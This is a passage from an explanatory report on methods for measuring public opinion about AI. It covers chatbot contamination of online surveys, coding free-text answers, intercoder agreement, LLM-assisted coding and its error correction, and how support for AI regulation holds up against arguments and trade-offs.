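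An estimate of 6% would fit an experiment by Xu and Malkin (2026) in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They gave 250 people a survey about drones and recorded their keystrokes and pasted text. They suspected chatbot use by under 10% of respondents on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another site that pays people for small tasks. None of the 50 Prolific users they asked not to use AI appeared to use it. But with so few people, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, so the request may have made little difference. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to worse answers.

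AI agents that complete whole surveys by themselves are a separate problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that flagged 16% of the data from Mechanical Turk as apparently automated, probably by older bots, and found very little sign of AI agents on nearly all widely used platforms. Andrew Gordon, one of the study's researchers, works for Prolific and co-wrote *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), which disputes the evidence that AI contamination of surveys is substantial. Work by Sehgal and colleagues, who report no competing interests, supports the view that the problem is small on Prolific.

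How much damage machine-written answers do depends on how different they are from human ones. If a share *m* of answers come from chatbots, and a theme appears in a share *h* of human answers and *c* of chatbot answers, the researcher will record

(1 − *m*)*h* + *mc*.

Suppose 20% of human answers and 80% of chatbot answers mention the benefits of AI. The researcher would record about 24% if chatbots wrote 6% of the answers, and 68% if they wrote 80%. Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that chatbot answers were more uniform and more positive than human ones, so including them would tend to make the public look more united and more positive than it is.

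It is hard to tell whether a particular answer was written with AI. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, a colleague of Janet Xu's first became suspicious of answers that were unusually long, polite and free of typos. One reply from 2023 that Rethink Priorities quotes fits this description, listing eight benefits of AI in a single sentence and then calling for attention to ethical issues, but some people write that way without AI.

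### People who volunteer their views

Governments also collect opinions on AI in people's own words through public consultations. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined one consultation in each of Australia, Colombia and the United States. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. That is far below 1% of the population in each country, and about one comment per million people in the United States.

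The people who replied were also unusual. Academics sent more than half of the Colombian responses, and only 36% of the published Australian ones came from individuals. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments, but that consultation was about whether developers should make the inner workings of powerful models freely available. People with no view on that subject had little reason to take part, and the anonymous contributors strongly favoured open-source AI. Aaronson and Moreno criticise all three governments for doing too little to publicise the consultations.

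A consultation can still turn up a legal problem or a technical objection that 500 randomly chosen people would miss, but it can't measure how many people share a view. More comments from self-selected people wouldn't fix that. Anthropic's 80,508 interviews have the same limitation, because the company invited every Claude user and heard only from those who chose to reply.

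## Turning free text into percentages

In Anthropic's interviews, 6.7% of interviewees raised existential risk. Figures like this depend on coding, the step in which people or a model assign free-text answers to categories. Different categories could have produced a different percentage from the same answers.

### Writing a codebook

A researcher starts by reading a sample of the answers and noting which themes recur. Haaland and colleagues recommend that two people do this separately and then merge their lists, using labels close to the respondents' own words. "AI will take jobs" is a better label than "labour-market disruption". A researcher testing a theory can take the categories from the theory instead. Either way, the result is a codebook that defines each category and gives examples of answers that belong in it and similar answers that don't.

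Two people then code the same answers independently and measure how often they agree. If they often disagree, they rewrite the vague definitions and try again with new answers. A third person can settle the remaining disputes. Once agreement is high enough, one person or a computer codes the rest, and the researcher counts the answers in each category. The coders should not know what the researcher hopes to find. Haaland and colleagues also warn that after many rounds, coders may agree because they have learned to ignore ambiguity in the answers, which makes the results look more reliable without making them more accurate.

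Suppose a pollster asks what the country's most important problem is and someone writes, "AI will take my kids' jobs and nobody in Washington cares." A coder could file this under technology because AI is the cause, under unemployment because lost jobs are the harm, or under government because the person is complaining about Washington. If the codebook allows only one code per answer, it needs a rule for choosing. If the rule is to code the harm, the answer counts toward unemployment, and the published percentages don't show that it mentioned AI.

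A codebook that allows several codes per answer would count the answer in all three categories. If nine other people each named one problem, the ten answers would receive 12 codes, and the percentages would add up to 120%.

### Counting reasons for worrying about AI

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) asked 1,515 Americans for the main reason they rated AI's risks to society as high. The percentages add up to about 129%, including the 16% who gave no answer. Of all those asked, 9% cited job loss. That figure rises to about 11% if people who gave no answer are excluded, and job loss makes up about 8% of all the reasons given. All three figures are correct, so a report has to state which one it uses.

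Pew also combined related codes into groups, and this grouping can affect which reasons look most important. The most common reason, at 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. The five narrower codes in that group add up to more than 27% (32%) because Pew counted each person only once per group. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, an answer about criminals using AI to fake "people's likeness and voice" illustrates the category for malicious uses, but it would also fit the category for being unable to tell what is real, which includes deepfakes. Each category got 11%, so a single category for fakes and fraud could have reached 22%, which would have made it the second most common reason.

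A code may also need to record which side a person takes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether it should seem human, 131 wanted this, 76 opposed it and 22 had mixed or unclear views. A count of mentions would have hidden this disagreement. Even when everyone counted under a code is in favour, they may want different things. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%, but some of these people wanted expert consensus and others wanted unpopular views that they thought were being censored.

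### How much two coders agree

The simplest measure of agreement between two coders is the share of answers they code the same way. If they decide whether each of 200 answers mentions job loss, the measure is the share of those 200 on which they make the same decision.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 160 | 170 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

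They agree on 180 answers, or 90%. But most answers don't mention job loss, so they would often agree even if they weren't reading carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each coder chose "yes" 15% of the time. If they had done so at random, both would have chosen "yes" for 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of answers and "no" for 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, so they would have agreed on 74.5% by chance. Kappa compares the agreement above that level with the most that was possible:

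κ = (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745) = 0.61.

Raw agreement is even more misleading for rare themes. If both coders marked a theme as present in 2 answers and absent in 190, and each marked it as present in 4 answers where the other did not, they would agree on 96% of the 200 answers. Kappa would be only 0.31, because they would agree on just 2 of the 10 answers that either coder marked as containing the theme.

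Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works with more than two coders. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) used it in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* to measure how much they agreed with each other when coding texts from 14 political science studies. On whether a text concerned commercial issues, they agreed 90% of the time on average, but alpha was only 0.37.

Low agreement can come from unclear instructions rather than careless coders. On a task about an adversary's domestic politics, alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 after the three researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The same coders read the same texts both times, so the original instructions had probably caused much of the disagreement, although reading the texts a second time may also have helped.

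### Automated methods

A keyword count needs only a list of words, so it is fast and anyone can repeat it. But a search for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" would miss "robots will replace us" and would count "AI doesn't worry me" only as a mention of AI. Keyword counts are therefore more useful for finding answers about a subject than for working out people's opinions of it.

A topic model needs no codebook. It finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same answers, then treats each group as a topic and each answer as a mixture of topics. The researcher chooses the number of topics and interprets each one. A structural topic model also uses information about respondents, such as their age or party, to estimate how the share of each topic differs between groups. Both kinds need many answers, preferably longer than a few words. They can also merge themes that the researcher wanted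 to keep apart, and a theme in 2% of answers may not get its own topic.

Hobbs and Green (2025), in *Categorizing Topics Versus Inferring Attitudes*, argue that people often make a narrow statement to convey a more general attitude. They use patterns in people's words to estimate what else each person could have said. For example, one person who writes about jobs and another who writes about deepfakes may both be expressing a general distrust of AI, and counting the two topics separately would miss this.

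A classifier learns categories from answers that people have already coded. It can be accurate, but it may need thousands of examples, and researchers usually have to train a new one for each subject and language. A language model can work from the codebook without training examples, but it needs clear definitions and written instructions, and researchers need a set of hand-coded answers to check its work. Researchers can also fine-tune a language model by training it further on hand-coded answers, but this takes almost as much human work as training a classifier.

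### Testing language models against people

von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, tested language models on 5,072 German answers about why people took part in a survey. Two researchers had sorted the answers into 22 categories with a kappa of 0.91. The study scored each model with F1, which combines the share of its uses of a category that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. A score of 1 is perfect. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.71 across the categories when the instructions included one example of each. After fine-tuning on 4,048 hand-coded answers, it scored 0.87 on the remaining 1,024.

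An older trained classifier had a median score of 0.83, compared with at most 0.72 for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The language models did very well on common, clear reasons such as payment and fun, but very badly on catch-all categories such as "other" and "no reason". They put too few answers in "other", which was one of the five largest categories. In a survey about AI, similar errors could lead researchers to count vague or empty answers as opinions.

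Those results are from late 2024 and early 2025, and newer models have done better relative to people. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same texts and instructions they had used themselves. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to code answers to two open questions. In the table, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

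| Test | Between people | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven tasks on which people agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven tasks on which people agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, what people want from AI | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, two questions | 0.87 and 0.89 | 0.82 and 0.84 |

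The ranges for Nakamura and colleagues leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did much worse. The other models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and they tended to disagree on the same texts that divided people. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human coders on quality alone. But they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more than their coders, who had no training or practice on the tasks.

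A model that agrees with human coders as well as they agree with each other won't necessarily produce the same percentages either. In the study by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, the model agreed with a human coder slightly more than the two human coders agreed with each other, but it assigned codes more readily and so produced higher counts.

Language models seem less reliable at inventing categories than at applying them. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had a model build its own codebook while reading answers one after another, the categories became too broad or redundant. Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, had more success with GPT-5.4, which sorted 903 answers from doctoral students into categories of its own. They compared its categories with a person's using an index that checks, for every pair of answers, whether both grouped them together. The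 index averaged 0.61, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, but ranged from 0.35 for a question on improving students' finances to 0.85 for one inviting any other comments. Only one person coded each question, so we can't tell whether two people would have agreed more.

### Weak checks on accuracy

Researchers can make a model look more accurate than it is by refining its instructions on the same answers they use to test it. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* used GPT-4o to separate relevant answers from gibberish and other poor responses. The model's codes matched the human codes for 89% of 1,200 answers, but Pew had revised the instructions several times after looking at the model's mistakes on those answers, so accuracy on new answers may have been somewhat lower. Haaland and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of answers for the final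 test.

The way researchers choose test answers can also affect how closely the model appears to agree with human coders. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of AI-generated scenarios about policy risks, added answers that the model had already placed in a less common category to get enough examples of it. It warns that this can inflate agreement and reports results for 100 randomly chosen answers separately. The model also agreed more with the coder who had turned the codebook into its instructions than with the other coder.

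Checking the coding on a small sample provides little information about rare themes. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people to name a political or social issue that mattered to them and checked the coding on 50 answers. Alpha was a respectable 0.81, but a theme in 2% of answers would appear, on average, only once in a sample that size.

Even when several models agree, their coding still needs to be compared with people's. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) used three models to code 756 answers and directly accepted the codes for the 445 on which all three agreed. The paper stresses that this agreement shows only that the coding is consistent. All three models could have misread an answer in the same way.

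### A pollster that changed its categories

Napolitan News Service, an American polling outlet, regularly asks 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in a few words. It sorts the answers with Sensemaker, a free tool that uses Google's Gemini model. Jigsaw, a unit within Google, built the tool to summarise large community discussions, according to its *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*.

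In mid-January, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) listed seven issues, none of them technology, and "other", which got 6%. Anyone who named AI must have been counted under "other" or a broader category such as the economy, so the results can't show how many people named it.

Three weeks later, Napolitan News Service apologised in *In Their Own Words* (2026) that changes to the tool had made its results hard to compare with earlier ones. The tool now produced narrower categories, including separate ones for Donald Trump and for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Immigration appeared to fall from 20% to 15%, but another 11% named ICE. If nobody was counted in both categories, the combined share rose to 26%.

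In June, Napolitan News Service again combined categories, adding foreign policy (7%), Iran (5%) and war (3%) to get 15%, and ranked the total second behind the economy. Separately, each would have ranked below politics (12%). Combining them is reasonable, but a pollster reporting a trend should do it the same way each time. To compare results from before and after a change in the coding tool, it could code one set of answers with both versions.

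### Why small errors matter for rare themes

A model's sensitivity is the share of answers about a theme that it finds. Its specificity is the share of all other answers that it correctly leaves out. Suppose 2% of people mention AI, and a model codes their answers with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. It finds 90% of the 2%, or 1.8%. It also wrongly includes 2% of the other 98%, or 1.96%. The reported share is

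0.9 × 2% + 0.02 × 98% = 3.76%,

or about 3.8%, nearly double the truth. More than half of the answers coded as AI are about something else, even though the model is right about 98% of all answers. For a theme that 40% of people mention, the same error rates would give 37.2%, which is much less misleading.

These errors also make relative changes and differences between groups look smaller. If the true share doubled from 2% to 4%, the reported share would rise only from 3.8% to 5.5%. If 1% of older people and 3% of younger people mentioned AI, the model would report 2.9% and 4.6%. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research showing that treating a model's labels as facts can also bias later statistical analysis, including its estimates of uncertainty.

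### Correcting the percentage

To correct the result, let *t* be the true share, *r* the reported share, *a* the sensitivity and *b* the specificity. The reported share combines the correct and incorrect inclusions:

*r* = *at* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *t*).

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*r* + *b* − 1)/(*a* + *b* − 1).

In the example, that is (0.0376 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0176/0.88, or 2%.

The researcher can estimate *a* and *b* by having people who haven't seen the model's labels code a random subsample. Suppose they code 500 answers and find 10 about AI. If the model labeled 9 of those 10 as about AI and 480 of the other 490 as not about AI, its estimated sensitivity is 90% and its specificity about 98%.

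But with 500 answers, the specificity has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. If it were really 97%, the corrected share would be 0.9%, and if it were 99%, 3.1%. The correction removes the bias on average but leaves a lot of uncertainty. It also works only if the model makes errors at the same rates on the rest of the answers, so a pollster shouldn't reuse old error rates after changing the question or the model.

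### Combining human and machine labels

One shortcut is to use human labels where they exist and machine labels everywhere else. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of errors in machine-coded text, compares this approach with others and notes that it can introduce bias from the model's mistakes. If people coded 500 of the 5,000 answers in the example, the shortcut would still give about 3.6%, because the model's errors would remain in the other 4,500.

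Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the machine labels differently. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a formula that can be rearranged as

estimate = *H* + λ(*M*₂ − *M*₁),

where *H* is the share that people found in the random subsample, *M*₁ is the share that the model found in the same subsample, and *M*₂ is the share it found in the remaining answers. The number λ sets how much weight the machine labels get.

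Suppose people label 2.2% of the subsample as mentioning AI, while the model labels 4.0% of the subsample and 3.7% of the remaining answers that way. The subsample probably contains slightly too many answers about AI by chance. With λ at 0.43, the estimate falls from 2.2% to about 2.1%. The model's tendency to overcount doesn't bias the result, because it affects *M*₁ and *M*₂ equally on average.

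With the error rates in the example and 500 of 5,000 answers coded by hand, the human labels alone would give a margin of error of 1.2 points. The combined estimate would reduce it to 1.0, about the same as hand-coding 800 answers. Setting λ to 1 would increase it to 1.4, because the machine labels are so often wrong about this rare theme. Researchers therefore choose λ to suit the quality of the machine labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that if those labels are uninformative, the required sample size is the same as without them.

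Design-based supervised learning, a related method, lets people read more of the answers that are likely to matter. The only requirement is that every answer has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. In the example, the model would label about 188 of the 5,000 answers as AI. People could read all 188 and a random 1,000 of the other 4,812. If they found 90 answers about AI in the first group and 2 in the second, each of those 2 would represent about 4.8 answers, for a total of about 10. The estimate would then be 100 out of 5,000, or 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.5 points. For a rare theme such as AI, this is more precise than reading the same number of answers chosen entirely at random, which would give a margin of 0.8 points.

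A model can also give a probability instead of a yes or no. Yes-or-no labels lose information because an answer with a 55% chance of being about AI and one with a 99% chance would both become "yes". *Beyond Hard Labels* finds that keeping the probabilities can improve the precision of estimates that combine human and machine labels.

All these corrections assume the human labels are right. If someone writes only "technology is moving too fast", two careful labelers could reasonably disagree about whether the answer is about AI. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range for such cases. If 2% of answers are clearly about AI and another 1.5% are ambiguous, the share is between 2% and 3.5%.

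### What a study should publish

Other researchers can check a study's categories only if they can see the codebook, including its examples and its rule for answers that fit several categories. If a language model did the coding, they also need its full instructions and exact version. Pew published its full prompt for filtering out poor responses. Haaland and colleagues add that results from a commercial model may become impossible to reproduce if the company withdraws it, which is a reason to consider a model that researchers can download and keep.

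The study should report agreement for each category, since a good average can hide poor agreement on a rare one. It should also state how many answers people checked, how the researchers chose those answers, and whether they had already used them to refine the instructions. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of how published papers use language models, recorded each paper's prompt, model, validation and reasons for its choices, which is a useful minimum list of what to report.

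Readers also need to know whether each percentage is a share of respondents, of people who answered or of all mentions. They need the full list of categories too, including the small ones. A chart in Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) shows only answers that at least 4% of voters gave, with the rest in a separate document. Such a chart would usually leave out AI, because fewer than 4% of people usually name it when asked about problems in an open-ended question.

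Publishing the answers themselves would allow the most thorough check, but people sometimes reveal details that could identify them. Haaland and colleagues suggest restricting access in those cases. Even when the text has to stay private, researchers can still publish the human and machine codes for each checked answer, along with the chance that the answer was selected for checking. Other researchers could then calculate the error rates and correct the percentages.

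## Whether support survives costs and counterarguments

Careful coding of open-ended answers can show what reasons people give for wanting AI regulated, but not whether they would still want it if it raised prices or slowed growth. Respondents give up nothing by answering yes to "do you support regulating AI?", and the question doesn't mention any drawbacks, so on Zaller and Feldman's account many people will answer without thinking of one.

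Researchers can test this support without bringing people together. They can show respondents arguments from both sides, make them choose between regulation and something else they value, measure how a message changes their answers, or have them discuss the issue with a language model.

### A briefing, ten arguments and a decision

An informed survey gives respondents a briefing and arguments for and against a policy before asking for their judgement. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation developed its own version because people often lack key information and haven't heard the main arguments, which makes their answers sensitive to small changes in wording. The program aims to put respondents in a policymaker's position.

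The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,202 adults. Respondents first read about what AI does, its benefits and the harm it has caused. They then read a proposal to require new AI programs to pass tests before being used for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. The government or an independent tester would check each program for security, bias and compliance with the law. Respondents rated five arguments for this "pre-testing" and five against it, in alternating order. Finally, they scored the proposal from 0 to 10 and said whether they favoured or opposed it.

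On average, 82% found a supporting argument convincing and 63% found an opposing one convincing. These figures total 145%, so many people must have found arguments on both sides convincing. Some were probably torn, but acquiescence may also have raised both figures. The relative gap was larger for arguments rated "very convincing", with an average of 41% giving that rating to a supporting argument and 21% to an opposing one.

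The most successful opposing argument, that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests, convinced 69%. Another, that companies would pass the cost on to consumers and innovation could slow, convinced 60%.

After respondents had considered the costs and counterarguments, 79% favoured pre-testing and 20% opposed it. Only 70% had scored it above 5, the point labelled "just tolerable", so at least 9% of respondents favoured pre-testing without having scored it above that point.

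### Support with and without the arguments

The Program for Public Consultation put the same ten arguments to 3,610 registered voters in February 2024. In February 2026, it asked 2,509 adults about many of the same proposals but seems to have left out the arguments, according to its *Common Ground 2026* (2026). It chose the questions because they had won support from both parties in earlier surveys that included briefings and arguments, according to its *Common Ground in Colorado's Battleground District?* (2026).

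| Proposal | 2024, with arguments | 2025, with arguments | 2026, apparently without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-testing of AI programs that make important decisions | 81% (Republicans 76%, Democrats 88%) | 79% (Republicans 84%, Democrats 81%) | 78% (Republicans 78%, Democrats 82%) |
| Labels on publicly shared deepfakes | 83% (Republicans 83%, Democrats 85%) | 80% (Republicans 83%, Democrats 81%) | 86% (Republicans 89%, Democrats 88%) |
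| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% (Republicans 83%, Democrats 86%) | 80% (Republicans 83%, Democrats 78%) | 82% (Republicans 85%, Democrats 83%) |

The last two columns give a rough idea of the arguments' effect. The 2025 and 2026 surveys also covered government audits of AI programs (78% and 74%) and a treaty against weapons that fire without human control (74% and 79%). Across all five proposals, support averaged 78% with arguments and 80% without. The surveys were about six months apart and the treaty question changed slightly, so a difference of 2 points means little. But the results show no sign that support falls sharply when people hear opposing arguments.

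Ratings of the arguments about pre-testing changed more than support for it did. Between 2024 and 2025, the average share who found an opposing argument convincing rose from 56% to 63%, while the share for supporting arguments fell from 85% to 82%. The gap shrank from 29 points to 19, but support for pre-testing fell by only 2 points. The 2024 survey covered registered voters and the 2025 survey covered all adults, which could explain some of the change in ratings. Many people may also decide early and then rate the arguments without letting them affect the decision.

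Support in the informed surveys is also similar to support in ordinary polls. The 79% for pre-testing falls between the 65% who wanted a formal review before release in an AI Policy Institute poll and the 86% who wanted independent safety standards in a Quinnipiac poll. The parties differ more on general questions. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 77% among Democrats and 72% among independents, so it must have been below 65% among Republicans. Republicans may dislike "regulation" in general more than they dislike a particular test.

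The Program doesn't ask respondents for a decision before they read the arguments, so its surveys can't show how many people changed their minds. An experiment that gave a random half of the sample the proposal without the arguments would measure the arguments' effect directly, which none of these comparisons can do.

The 2026 results also can't show how often the two parties agree. The Program reports 106 policies that majorities of both parties support nationally, but it chose the questions because earlier surveys had found such agreement.

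### Who writes the arguments

The fairness of an informed survey depends on the arguments it presents. The Program for Public Consultation's *What is Public Consultation?* says the program invites policymakers and advocates on different sides to propose and approve the material. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that experts from each side reviewed the 2025 survey, but doesn't name them. Naming them would let readers judge whether the opponents of regulation had a strong representative.

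The questionnaire cites some of its sources. Its opposing arguments are ones that real opponents make. They draw on the Center for Data Innovation, which has published principles for regulation "that does not harm AI innovation", and on a group that accused Democrats of plotting to make AI "woke".

Even so, the arguments for pre-testing are more vivid than those against it. One describes software that wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud, some of whom then lost their homes. Another says that insurers' programs wrongly denied treatment to hundreds of thousands. The opposing side mentions "some hiccups" but gives no example of a useful product that testing would delay and no estimate of the cost. Before respondents read the first argument, the text also compares pre-testing to the testing of new drugs.

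A more serious omission from the ten arguments is opponents' frequent warning that strict AI rules would hand China the lead. The proposal is also about software that makes decisions about people, so the 79% is weak evidence of support for limits on the most powerful general-purpose models.

The samples are another weakness. The Program's 2025 and 2026 surveys on AI used online panels that people choose to join, whereas its earlier surveys on other subjects used a panel that Nielsen Scarborough recruited by phone and mail using probability sampling. People willing to spend 20 minutes reading about AI policy may also be more interested in government than the average American.

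### Falling behind China

Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were more opposed than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than didn't. A year earlier, the firm had found that most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Many people evidently want both stricter rules and the lead, so pollsters have to make them choose to find out which matters more.

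A poll question must state a drawback in the option that has it. In December 2025, about 80% of voters told Fox News that they favoured developing AI carefully to manage risks, and about 20% favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But the careful option didn't mention falling behind, so people could choose it while believing that America would still lead. Change Research's question is a harder test, although possibly losing the lead is still an abstract drawback to most voters.

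People might also pick whichever option sounds safest. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found that 66% of voters preferred mandatory standards, while 21% preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's. When asked to choose between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. Most voters therefore want limits, but not the strictest ones offered. However, the institute made the standards more appealing by saying they would prevent AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control.

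People who agree on a yes/no question may disagree when they have to choose between alternatives. In the Maryland survey of February 2026, 77% of Americans, including 78% of Republicans, favoured working with other countries on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. In May, voters in a poll for Fox News (2026) had to choose between coordinating AI regulation with other countries and acting independently. They split 51% to 49%, and about 60% of Republicans chose acting independently. If the two samples were comparable, at least 38% of Republicans would support a treaty but prefer to act independently.

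Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. The two views may be consistent, since a treaty would also restrict China.

None of these questions included a dollar amount. The Maryland argument mentioned unspecified costs to consumers, and Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentioned only slower development. A pollster could tell three random groups that AI rules would add $5, $20 or $50 a month, respectively, to a household's bills and measure how quickly support falls as the cost rises.

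### Randomised policy packages

A conjoint experiment tests several features of a policy at once. Researchers build packages by choosing each feature at random, then show people two packages at a time and ask which they prefer. The randomization balances out the other features across many choices, so if people choose packages with a certain feature more often, that feature must be the cause.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each of the eight possible packages aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, had either governments or technology firms write the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally. After reading a short text on the benefits and risks, each person compared nine pairs of packages, three each about AI in the workplace, in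 policing and in warfare.

Putting safety first made people 12 points more likely to choose a package, which means they chose about 56% of the safety packages and 44% of the innovation packages. This understates the preference, because in three of every seven pairs both packages had the same aim. In those pairs, people chose a package with that aim whatever they preferred, so each one had a 50% chance on average. If *x* is the share who chose safety when the aims differed,

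3/7 × 50% + 4/7 × *x* = 56%,

which gives an *x* of about 60%. That is a clear majority, but a much smaller one than the 80% who chose care over speed in the Fox News poll. Part of the gap could be due to the countries, although the United States was among those with the strongest preference for safety.

The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. On average, people preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these preferences varied by country.

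| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
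| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, which matches the even split Fox News found. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable leaned more toward safety, but whether they were on the left or the right made no difference.

Many participants seem to have answered carelessly. About 39% failed a demanding attention check. People chose the first package in a pair 56% of the time and the second 44%, so being listed first affected choices about as much as prioritising safety did. Random assignment keeps the tendency to pick the first package from favouring any feature, but careless answers make real preferences look weaker. Effects were slightly larger among participants who passed the check.

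The experiment is better evidence of what kind of regulation people prefer than of whether they want any, because participants couldn't choose to leave AI unregulated. In separate ratings, even the less popular features scored above the midpoint of the scale, but the packages didn't include any information about their costs.

A future experiment could add price as a fourth feature. Suppose putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a package, and every extra $10 on a monthly bill made them 4 points less likely to choose it. Putting safety first would then be worth 12/4 × $10, or $30 a month, to them on average.

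### A talk at Harvard

Whether arguments change people's minds is a separate question from what they choose when a survey lists the costs. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions.

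Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That increase looks larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the middle of each. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which counts as a 20-point rise. But of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down. The average is a better guide here, and it rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

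People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so people impressed by new arguments might have underestimated how much they had known before. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found no clear change among AI experts who read articles on AI safety.

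The audience was very different from the general public. They had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question about the probability of extinction from AI was 5%. People who choose to hear an argument may be easier to persuade than people who would not have attended.

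The study also had no control group. Some attendees may have raised their estimates because they felt they should agree with the speaker they had just heard, even though the poll was anonymous. Others may have thought harder about the question the second time. A comparison group that answered twice but heard a talk on another subject would show how much of the 6-point rise came from the arguments. Soares, who gave the talk, was also an author of the study.

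### Randomised tests of messages

In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). They randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced statement about AI and automation from an invented politician, or to a control group that read none. The optimistic politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology, the pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

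In the control group, which was given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that figure by 2.6 points and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. The balanced statement, which gave both sides, raised it by 4.0.

About 61% of respondents still wanted government intervention after reading only the optimistic case, which is the best evidence that support can withstand a counterargument. But "intervention" is broader than regulation. Someone convinced by the optimistic statement might want the government to subsidise AI, and both the optimistic and balanced statements increased support for innovation tax credits.

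Warnings about extinction don't seem to distract people from nearer problems. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi found that such warnings made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms.

Many message tests measure which statements people like, which is easier than measuring whether the statements change minds. In *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that campaigns on AI, showed voters quotes from prominent people on both sides, in random order and without the speakers' names. Leaving out the names keeps voters from reacting to the speaker, and random order keeps one quote from always coming first, but neither shows whether a quote changes minds. To measure persuasion, the institute would need to randomly assign voters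 to read different quotes and then ask them all the same policy question.

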